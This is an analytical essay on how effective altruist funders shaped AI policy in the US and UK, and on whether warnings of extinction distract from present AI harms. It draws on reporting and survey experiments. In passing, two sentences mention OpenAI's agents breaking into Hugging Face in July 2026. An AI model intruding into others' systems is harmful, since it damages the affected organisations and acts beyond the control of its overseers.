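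Outside groups have also long paid for congressional staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and scientific societies pay for many of them. When Open Philanthropy advertised its fellowship in 2021, it cited this programme and TechCongress, a newer fellowship for technologists, as successful examples. In 2019, 100 congressional offices were interested in the association's 30 fellows, and in 2020 TechCongress received seven offers for each of its fellows. Bordelon reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were also helping to pay for AI fellows whom the association had placed in the Senate.

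The comparison makes Horizon look less unusual, but it also shows how a donor can set an agenda without giving instructions. If congressional offices want far more specialists than they can get, whoever pays for additional ones helps decide which subjects Congress knows about. The scientific association draws on many societies with different interests, while Horizon's first group depended on one donor that had already said AI and biotechnology were among its top priorities.

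Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took senior posts in the Biden White House in 2021. Open Philanthropy had supplied almost all of the centre's money, $97 million in total. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny then recruited Ben Buchanan from the same centre under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers in effect paid for his work in government, whereas donors paid for the Horizon fellows'.

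### Whether the fellows agreed with the donor

Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, but the published criteria were a little less neutral. Open Philanthropy's call for applicants asked for interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. Bordelon found a document from August 2022 that invited candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also promised "ideological diversity" and said candidates did not have to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's website no longer carries that language.

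A programme that selects people for their interests can also select for their beliefs, even if it never asks about them. Someone who applied in 2021 to work on the long-term effects of AI was probably more worried about them than the average technology specialist. Recruitment channels add to this effect. An opportunities board on effectivealtruism.org advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", although the fellowship also recruits elsewhere. It is reasonable to assume that Horizon fellows as a group lean toward the donor's view, but not that any particular fellow does. A survey comparing them with TechCongress fellows would be a fair test, but Bordelon's articles contain no such comparison.

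Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the first fellows. He said Horizon's founders had begun the work as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they had a legal entity of their own. But the original advertisement was in Open Philanthropy's name throughout. It said that outside advisers would "help us review and evaluate applications" and that Open Philanthropy would pay some fellows directly. The two accounts are consistent only if "us" meant the consultants.

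*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, by Bordelon, includes more direct testimony about pressure at a research centre. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on global catastrophic biological risks, explicitly to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for the centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had never funded it to work on existential risks.

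Connell is only one witness, and her former employer disputes her account. Several other sceptical researchers spoke to Politico only anonymously because they feared losing money from groups linked to effective altruism. Their fear is evidence that the funder had a chilling effect, but it is weaker evidence of how common that effect was, since those who agree to discuss a funder's power with a reporter are likely to be the most troubled by it.

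### RAND and Biden's executive order

The best evidence of policy drafting concerns RAND, a large think tank that does much of its research for the US government. Matheny became its chief executive after leaving the White House. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants.

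That April, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups established by the founder of eBay. Alstott said he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told the recipients that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, explained that the document was not yet final.

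President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In December, Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key part in writing it. His story drew on a recording of a meeting where RAND employees objected to the organisation's work on AI. Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Bordelon about the story in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. According to Liberty Nation, the Politico article quoted one AI researcher who said that RAND had gone beyond technical help and become an "influence operation" because it was the first to recommend key provisions.

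A RAND spokesperson acknowledged that the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions of Biden's executive order, according to a letter from Cruz to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes Hiday, who described RAND's ordinary business as researching important topics and sharing the results. Politico's sources described "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which deals with safety and security.

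Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, argued that RAND's role was even larger. He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before Biden signed it. But if RAND was already helping the White House, Alstott may have recommended measures he knew were already planned. Dated drafts would show who proposed each measure first. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role and provide documents.

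In his letter, Cruz counted about $16 million from Open Philanthropy as funding for work on AI risk, although roughly two-thirds of it was for biosecurity. He also saw the order as a plan to control what Americans could say online, a concern that has little to do with effective altruists' worries about extinction.

RAND says strict rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Bordelon told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy usually attaches few conditions beyond the area it wants researchers to study. If so, the donor could still have affected which questions RAND had the staff to answer when the White House called, even if RAND's analysts were free to reach their own conclusions.

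### What the order contained

Section 4 required companies to notify the government when they trained very powerful models, and to report their security measures and safety test results. This applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Section 4 also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to write guidelines for testing AI systems. Biden did not create a licensing system, although Matheny had recommended licences to Congress and Alstott had circulated a plan for them.

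Much of the rest of the order dealt with present harms, with separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. It directed the attorney general to examine the use of AI in sentencing and policing, and the housing department to issue guidance on discrimination by tenant-screening software. The White House budget office had to set minimum safeguards for government systems that affect people's rights or safety, drawing on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote that blueprint, was also one of the main critics of Open Philanthropy's influence in Bordelon's reporting. The order therefore used the work of people on both sides of the dispute.

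Biden's executive order on AI had stronger measures for catastrophic risk than for present harms. The clearest new obligation for private companies was to report on large models. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry. The sections on discrimination and work mostly told agencies to study problems or issue guidance, partly because a law about national defence could not easily support rules on hiring software. Critics can fairly point to this difference, but their complaint that catastrophic risk crowded out present harms does not fit the order well.

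The White House had also been working on policy for advanced AI before the order. In July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including to test models before release and share information about risks. It would very probably have issued an order on AI without RAND. RAND may have made the reporting requirement more detailed or led to it sooner, but nobody outside the process has published the drafts that would show whether it did.

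There is even less sign of a changed result in Congress. Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI legislation in May 2024. Its most prominent request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research and development outside defence, and it did not propose licences. Congress did not pass Blumenthal's licensing plan either. Fellows may have improved their senators' questions or changed a few clauses. If Open Philanthropy wanted Congress to restrict advanced AI, it did not succeed, despite nearly $3 million in funding and fellows in four well-placed offices.

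### The House letter to NIST

The RAND story soon reached the House Science Committee. On 14 December 2023, six of its members, three from each party, wrote to the director of NIST about the new US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had placed within NIST. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists the signatories, who included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that they praised the agency's efforts on trustworthy AI but worried that it might fund outside groups whose research was not transparent.

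The lawmakers objected mainly to the procedure. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST staff told the committee on 2 November that the agency planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The lawmakers also criticized the quality of some safety research, saying that outside groups often "hide behind secrecy" and give no evidence for their claims.

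The letter did not name either group. Two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told Politico that one was RAND. A footnote in the letter gives their account some support by citing a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. Lucas's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny that the letter was about RAND. A NIST spokesperson said the agency was looking at options for a competitive process and had made no decisions.

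NIST would have funded these grants, not foundations. The worry was that donors had already helped RAND build the staff and reputation to win public money. The letter also shows the ordinary checks working, because legislators learned of an uncompetitive award before it was made and objected. They did not want to close the institute. In February 2024, three of the six, including Lofgren, joined other members in requesting another $10 million to set it up, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024).

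### Sunak's advisers and the Bletchley summit

In Britain the charge is mostly about the government's agenda. In 2023 Politico's European edition linked Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's new interest in AI safety to effective altruism and Silicon Valley. Bordelon wrote that researchers affiliated with the movement now largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI. That October Byline Times (2023) published an investigation by the campaign group The Citizens, which warned that the government's Frontier AI Taskforce included adherents of the movement and was open to undue influence from private interests.

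Sunak's government had chosen Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to lead the taskforce. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth said AI safety had been short of resources while AI capabilities accelerated. According to Computer Weekly, members of his research team had worked at Microsoft and DeepMind, and at three research groups that have received money from Open Philanthropy: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. The taskforce was a government body, so its link to donors was through its researchers' previous employers and was weaker than the link between Open Philanthropy and the first Horizon fellows.

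According to the UK government, Matt Clifford was simultaneously one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, chair of the research agency ARIA and co-founder of the investment company Entrepreneur First. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) points out that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in his company. This is a reasonable worry about conflicts of interest, but it concerns a commercial tie to people in the AI industry and is not evidence about effective altruist donors.

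The UK government announced that its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 would cover the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models, as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* explains. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, objected in *AI Safety Summit* that this emphasis affected who got attention and therefore who got power. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, defended the choice by saying that no other international discussion had looked in depth at frontier AI alone.

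Who persuaded Sunak is less clear. He had met the heads of AI companies in May, before he appointed Hogarth, and the official account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats alongside disinformation and national security. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, reproduces that account. So he was hearing about catastrophe from company executives before most of the taskforce's researchers arrived. Advisers with ties to the movement probably helped keep the summit's scope narrow. Sunak also had his own reasons, including the chance for Britain to lead on a subject no other government had claimed.

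### Disclosure and conflicts of interest

Horizon disclosed many of its fellows' placements on its own website, where Bordelon also found that Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy advertised that congressional fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and with educating members about technology. Bordelon did not report that any law was broken, and he noted that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows non-profits to cover fellows' salaries.

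David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought this was not enough. He thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and AI companies. He compared it to a hypothetical case in which a pro-Israel lobby used a foundation with a neutral name to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the title "Horizon fellow" does not identify the donor, even if the information is online.

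Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, wanted a stricter rule that would bar fellows from working on issues where their funder has specific policy interests and from drafting laws that could benefit their backers. He had in mind Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that it was "misguided" to suppose that the donors or their grantees were motivated by money. That does not address the first restriction, since a donor can have a strong interest in a policy without expecting to profit from it.

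Stretton's rule would have kept Horizon's fellows away from AI bills. It would also have excluded the company-funded fellows and many scientists whose professional societies have views on science policy. Congress could reasonably adopt such a rule for everyone, but it would then have to pay for its own experts or do without them.

Horizon has been least open about its own funding. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon now operated independently, but he did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. A single grant from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, accounts for $11.8 million of that, or 39 percent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community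 Foundation, which both manage donor-advised funds. The original donors of nearly half the money are therefore hard to identify, and some of it may also have come from Moskovitz and Tuna.

### After the revocation

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. This ended the reporting requirement and the instructions on discrimination and privacy. Advisers can affect policy quickly through an executive order because it doesn't need a vote in Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. The Trump administration also rescinded a rule restricting chip exports. According to the Washington Examiner, Buchanan had been a key figure in Biden's efforts to restrict such exports, and Anthropic had urged Trump to keep the controls.

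Some of the institutions survived changes of government. Trump's officials kept the AI Safety Institute inside NIST and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's taskforce became a permanent institute, and the Labour government that replaced Sunak's has kept it.

The idea that government should assess advanced models has returned as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to strengthen a later executive order, number 14409. That order sets up classified government assessments of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and provides for "trusted partners" to get early access to the most advanced models. It relies on voluntary cooperation and is much narrower than Biden's, but it comes from an administration that treats effective altruists as opponents. Effective altruists may have made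 model testing respectable enough for their opponents to adopt. Alternatively, any government worried about cyberattacks might have reached the same policy, in which case the donors' money made less difference than either they or their critics suppose.

Horizon has grown under Trump. Its 2025 fellowship had 27 fellows, the largest group until then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The same page quotes Horizon's claim that its programmes had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy over three years. The fellowship alone has more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), so the 150 probably includes people from Horizon's other programmes.

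These people may matter more than the order did. When Founders Pledge evaluated Horizon, every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Over ten or twenty years, some of them will run offices and hire staff, whichever party is in power. In August 2026 Horizon closed applications for its 2027 fellowship, which again offers places in Congress, think tanks and the federal agencies that Trump's appointees now run.

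## The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A common objection to the donors' influence on policy is that talk of human extinction takes attention, money or lawmaking away from the harms AI systems already cause. This is true only if present harms get less of these than they would have if people had talked less about extinction. Heavy attention to extinction does not prove it, because interest in AI has grown so much since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 that both subjects could have gained.

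The claim comes in three versions, each needing different evidence. The first is that reading about extinction makes people worry less about discrimination or deepfakes, which an experiment can test. The second is that concern about extinction drew money and talented people away from work on present harms. Showing that would take grant totals and career records. The third is that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers, and the evidence for that would be how they spend their hearings and which laws they pass. A survey of voters cannot test this third version, because senators could spend the year on rogue AI even if voters stayed as worried as ever about biased hiring software.

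### The ethicists' case

Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, an article for WIRED a month after FTX collapsed, focused mainly on research. She thought reporters covering the movement's ties to Bankman-Fried had written too little about how its ideology was driving the AI research agenda. She also blamed that ideology for "a race to proliferate harmful systems". This charge goes further than distraction, because if she is right, money meant to make AI safe is adding to the harm. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is the obvious, though disputed, example.

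On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, whose authors replied three days later on the website of Gebru's institute (DAIR, 2023). They listed three continuing harms that they thought the letter ignored, and blamed longtermism for the omission: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

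The list is a little unfair to the letter. The letter's critics welcomed its proposal for watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, which is a remedy for the second harm. They also agreed with its signatories that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, which bears on the third. The letter's text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) also includes a question about automating away all the jobs. But the signatories left out the people who label data for low pay and the artists whose work companies took without asking.

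The statement's more original argument is that describing software as a powerful mind "misattributes agency", when responsibility belongs to the people who build it. Bender made the same point in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, saying that such language "shifts the people out of the frame". For instance, people say that AI needs enormous amounts of data when they mean that companies are collecting that data to build it.

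Genevieve Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, describes an algorithm used by hospitals across the United States that assigned Black patients half the care of equally sick white patients. It predicted what patients would cost instead of how ill they were, and the health system spends less on Black patients. Calling the algorithm biased leaves out that somebody chose cost as the thing to predict. When researchers removed cost, the racial bias went away.

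This argument would hold even if public attention were unlimited. But it is weakened because many people who fear extinction also want to hold companies responsible. Blumenthal's licensing plan and the reporting rule in Biden's order both put duties on AI developers. Talk of machines that act by themselves may still give a company an excuse. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Bender would presumably have preferred reporters to write that OpenAI had done it.

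The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson took a more conciliatory line in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. They accept that advanced AI may be dangerous but think the prevailing technical agenda cannot deal with the danger. They want a "sociotechnical" approach, which Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as studying the risks of a system together with the larger social systems it belongs to. A technical researcher might ask whether a model reliably follows instructions. Lazar and Nelson would also ask who gives the instructions and who suffers when they are bad. A safety researcher could agree with all of this and still be just as worried about extinction.

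Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and director of research at Gebru's institute, offer no such compromise in *The AI Con* (2025). They open the book with a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their p(doom), the probability that AI will destroy humanity, and got answers from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call this kind of talk "a ruse" that leaves people too distracted to see daily harms. They describe how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters in 2020, after facial recognition software matched his driver's licence to a video of someone else. In 2023, Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours because of a similar error.

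Bender and Hanna also think that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia hold nearly the same position. Both groups, they argue, believe that an all-powerful AI is coming soon and cannot be stopped, so both advertise the companies building it. Bender and Hanna even doubt how much the doomers care about the future. *The ouroboros of hype* (Walters, 2025) quotes them as writing that people worried about humanity's future ought to be working as hard as possible to decarbonise. A longtermist would answer that climate change is terrible but less likely than AI to kill everyone, so the dispute again depends on how probable those outcomes are.

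Whether talk of extinction is a distraction also depends on those probabilities. Time spent on it is wasted if the chance of extinction is practically zero, but a 1 percent chance would justify some of that time, even if it left lawmakers less for facial recognition. Bender and Hanna call the estimates fantasy. Nobody has derived them from data, but nobody has measured a probability of zero either, and the break-in at Hugging Face has made it harder to dismiss out-of-control AI systems as science fiction.

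### Public attention

Most versions of the charge assume that talk of extinction can make the public worry less about present harms. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a group of bioethicists complain that doomsayers, and the reporters who invite their predictions, do the public a disservice by drawing attention away from current problems. In 2023 Nature's editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it.

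Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, tested the assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards.

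One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing it. They realised that this question combined two others, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

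| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
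| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the 5 percent threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted P values correct for this. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm, and in Study 1 they raised them.

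Only one result supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger Study 3 did not replicate this result. Based on its P value, its results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. But Study 3 recruited no Britons, and its participants rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. A small distracting effect in Britain therefore remains possible.

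Participants' starting views also differed greatly from what the critics fear. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about equally for impact. Similarly, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

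An experiment like this leaves out some of the ways distraction could happen. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from following the news for years. They could also rate every risk highly, because a high score for one did not limit the scores they could give the others. An editor, however, has limited space on the front page. If she runs a story about extinction in place of one about wrongful arrests, readers never see the second story, and an experiment that chooses the headlines for its participants will not detect that loss.

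In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the rationalist site LessWrong, was less careful and cited the experiments to declare that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a better reading, which is that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

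### Research money and talent

Funding for AI safety has certainly grown, but the distraction claim holds only if AI ethics has lost something. A proper test would compare yearly grants to both fields from the same funders, but the databases that critics use mainly cover donors to safety. Some large foundations moved toward funding work on present harms while talk of extinction was at its height. In November 2023, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest.

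If Tuna and Moskovitz had not funded AI safety, they would probably have spent more on causes such as malaria and farm animals. Pinker's complaint about malaria nets is therefore easier to defend than the claim that the money would have gone to ethicists. Safety donors also fund some work that ethicists might approve of. For example, Open Philanthropy has supported Narayanan, and Tallinn has supported projects on fairness.

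The competition is more direct inside companies, because the same managers pay for both kinds of work. Lazar and Nelson noted in 2023 that major AI companies were purportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. This is some evidence that concern about extinction drew money away from present harms, but technology companies were dismissing staff in many departments at the time, and managers may have cut content moderation simply to save money.

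Some critics argue that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and leads companies to release harmful products faster. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* agrees and adds that poorer countries suffer much of the harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, doubts each step of this argument. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the investment may have increased the fear of extinction rather than the reverse. Even if the fear did attract money, extra investment need not stop anyone from working on present harms. The analysis concedes that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from those harms, but notes that companies talk a good deal about immediate problems that could hurt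 their brands.

Talent is harder to track than money. A young computer scientist who might have studied discrimination can now get a fellowship, a salary and a circle of friends by studying catastrophic risk, and at least a few people have probably switched. Gebru's charge about the research agenda is most believable here. One could test it by comparing the later careers of people who narrowly won AI safety fellowships with those of people who narrowly missed. If many of the rejected applicants went into AI ethics, that would suggest the fellowships are drawing people away from the field, whereas if they went to banks or AI companies, it has lost very little.

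### Lawmakers' time

The charge is more plausible when applied to legislators, because their time is limited. In the 2023 Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender wrote that corporate research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example was the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden that summer. The commitments were weak, as Hanna and Bender said, but they also covered watermarks and research on bias and privacy.

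In context, Schumer's question about p(doom) is also weaker evidence of distraction. He asked it at the eighth of nine forums, which was about doomsday scenarios, so the question was on topic. Earlier forums dealt with work, elections and privacy, among other subjects. Critics can still object that one full session was too many, or that the senators took the p(doom) estimates too seriously.

Wang (2024) argues more broadly in *Contesting AI Safety* that AI policy has increasingly concentrated on safety since ChatGPT appeared, whereas the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used the word to cover discrimination and bias as well. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, saw the same shift in more sympathetic speeches. Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and vulnerable groups, in her remarks around the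 Bletchley summit, but Chen objected that she still tied policy to the idea of safe AI. Biden's executive order partly fits this account, since its firmest duties on companies concerned very large models.

The laws that passed fit the charge less well. Wang wrote in September 2024, when California was about to pass a bill on catastrophic risk, but the governor vetoed it later that month. Colorado had already enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination that spring, which Smith describes as the first state law of its kind to cover employment, housing, credit and healthcare together. An even earlier New York City law requires bias audits of hiring software. California passed a narrower law on catastrophic risk in 2025, after these laws on bias.

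*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The Lords did not rule out catastrophe, but they put cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation first, months after Sunak had devoted an international summit to the most advanced models.

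Talk of extinction may still have drawn attention away from present harms. A committee's staff may have spent months on licensing that they could have spent on facial recognition, and the legislative record would not show the bills they never wrote. A historian could check by counting hearings, witnesses and staff assignments before and after 2023. Until someone does, the legislative record gives the distraction claim only modest support.

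### The March 2026 framework

The Trump administration's recommendations to Congress for a federal AI law have since become a difficult case for the claim. The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released on 20 March 2026, covers child protection, communities near data centres, copyright, free speech, innovation, the workforce and the overriding of state laws. Smith points out that it omits algorithmic bias, transparency, environmental effects and the privacy of adults. Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed* adds that it includes no promise of due process for people when software helps decide their benefits or their treatment by the courts.

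Fear of extinction is a poor explanation for these gaps. According to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), Trump had directed his special adviser for AI and his science and technology assistant to prepare the recommendations. The special adviser was Sacks, the critic of the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Less is on record about the other officials' views on extinction. But if Sacks's views prevailed, the policy was about as free of effective altruist influence as any in Washington, and it still contained nothing on bias.

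The administration left bias out of its legislative recommendations because it objects to rules against bias. In December 2025 Sacks called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling". Mondaq's *The Federal Administration Makes Legislative Recommendations for US AI Policy* reports that Trump's executive order that month said such laws may force AI models "to produce false results". These officials had considered discrimination and decided that the remedy was worse. They were willing to act on a kind of bias that did bother them. Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026) explains that the recommendation against censorship responds to conservatives who say technology companies are biased against them.

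So governments can neglect present harms without any help from people who worry about extinction, though those people may still have made the neglect worse in other governments. A defender of the distraction claim could also point to one line in the framework, a request that Congress ensure national security agencies can understand what the most advanced models can do. Even this administration addressed dangerous capabilities, though as a matter of national security and in consultation with the companies.

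The framework may also point to a harm that the distraction claim misses. Smith notes that an earlier order on "woke AI" linked companies' safety and moderation policies to a left-wing agenda. If officials see bias rules and extinction warnings as parts of one campaign to restrain AI, anger at one could also hurt the other. This is speculation, and the administration's hostility to anti-discrimination rules extends well beyond AI. The framework also has no legal force of its own, and EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* stresses that it does not change the federal and state laws that already govern AI.

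### Whether the two concerns share remedies

The usual reply to the ethicists is that both they and people who fear extinction need many of the same laws. A company that has to disclose its training data, let outsiders test its models and answer for the damage they cause will find it harder to release a biased or dangerous product. In 2023 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", asked for disclosure of training data and model design. Safety advocates have asked for reporting and testing. If the remedies overlap, time spent on one problem also helps with the other.

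Some researchers think present harms and existential risks overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harm from existing systems can make other existential risks worse, for example by affecting politics. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) would count work on bias, misinformation and privacy as safety research and judge every effort to prevent harm on its merits. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds that people in both camps want similar outcomes, and it proposes research that both could do.

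The overlap is real but smaller than this suggests. Biden's reporting rule covered models trained with enormous amounts of computing. The hospital algorithm and the software that led Detroit police to Robert Williams used far less. Lowering the threshold would not have helped much, because the problems were how police used a match and what the hospitals' software predicted. Similarly, a regulator could not use New York City's audits of hiring software to judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Disclosure and liability can serve both purposes, but somebody still has to decide which systems to examine first.

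Each side also has people who resist the alliance. Mike Solana of Pirate Wires told Semafor that putting existential risk and biased image generators under the same heading was a "purposeful confusion of terms". He thinks the two problems are obviously different and that the confusion benefits people preoccupied with diversity. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* contrasts his view with Nelson's.

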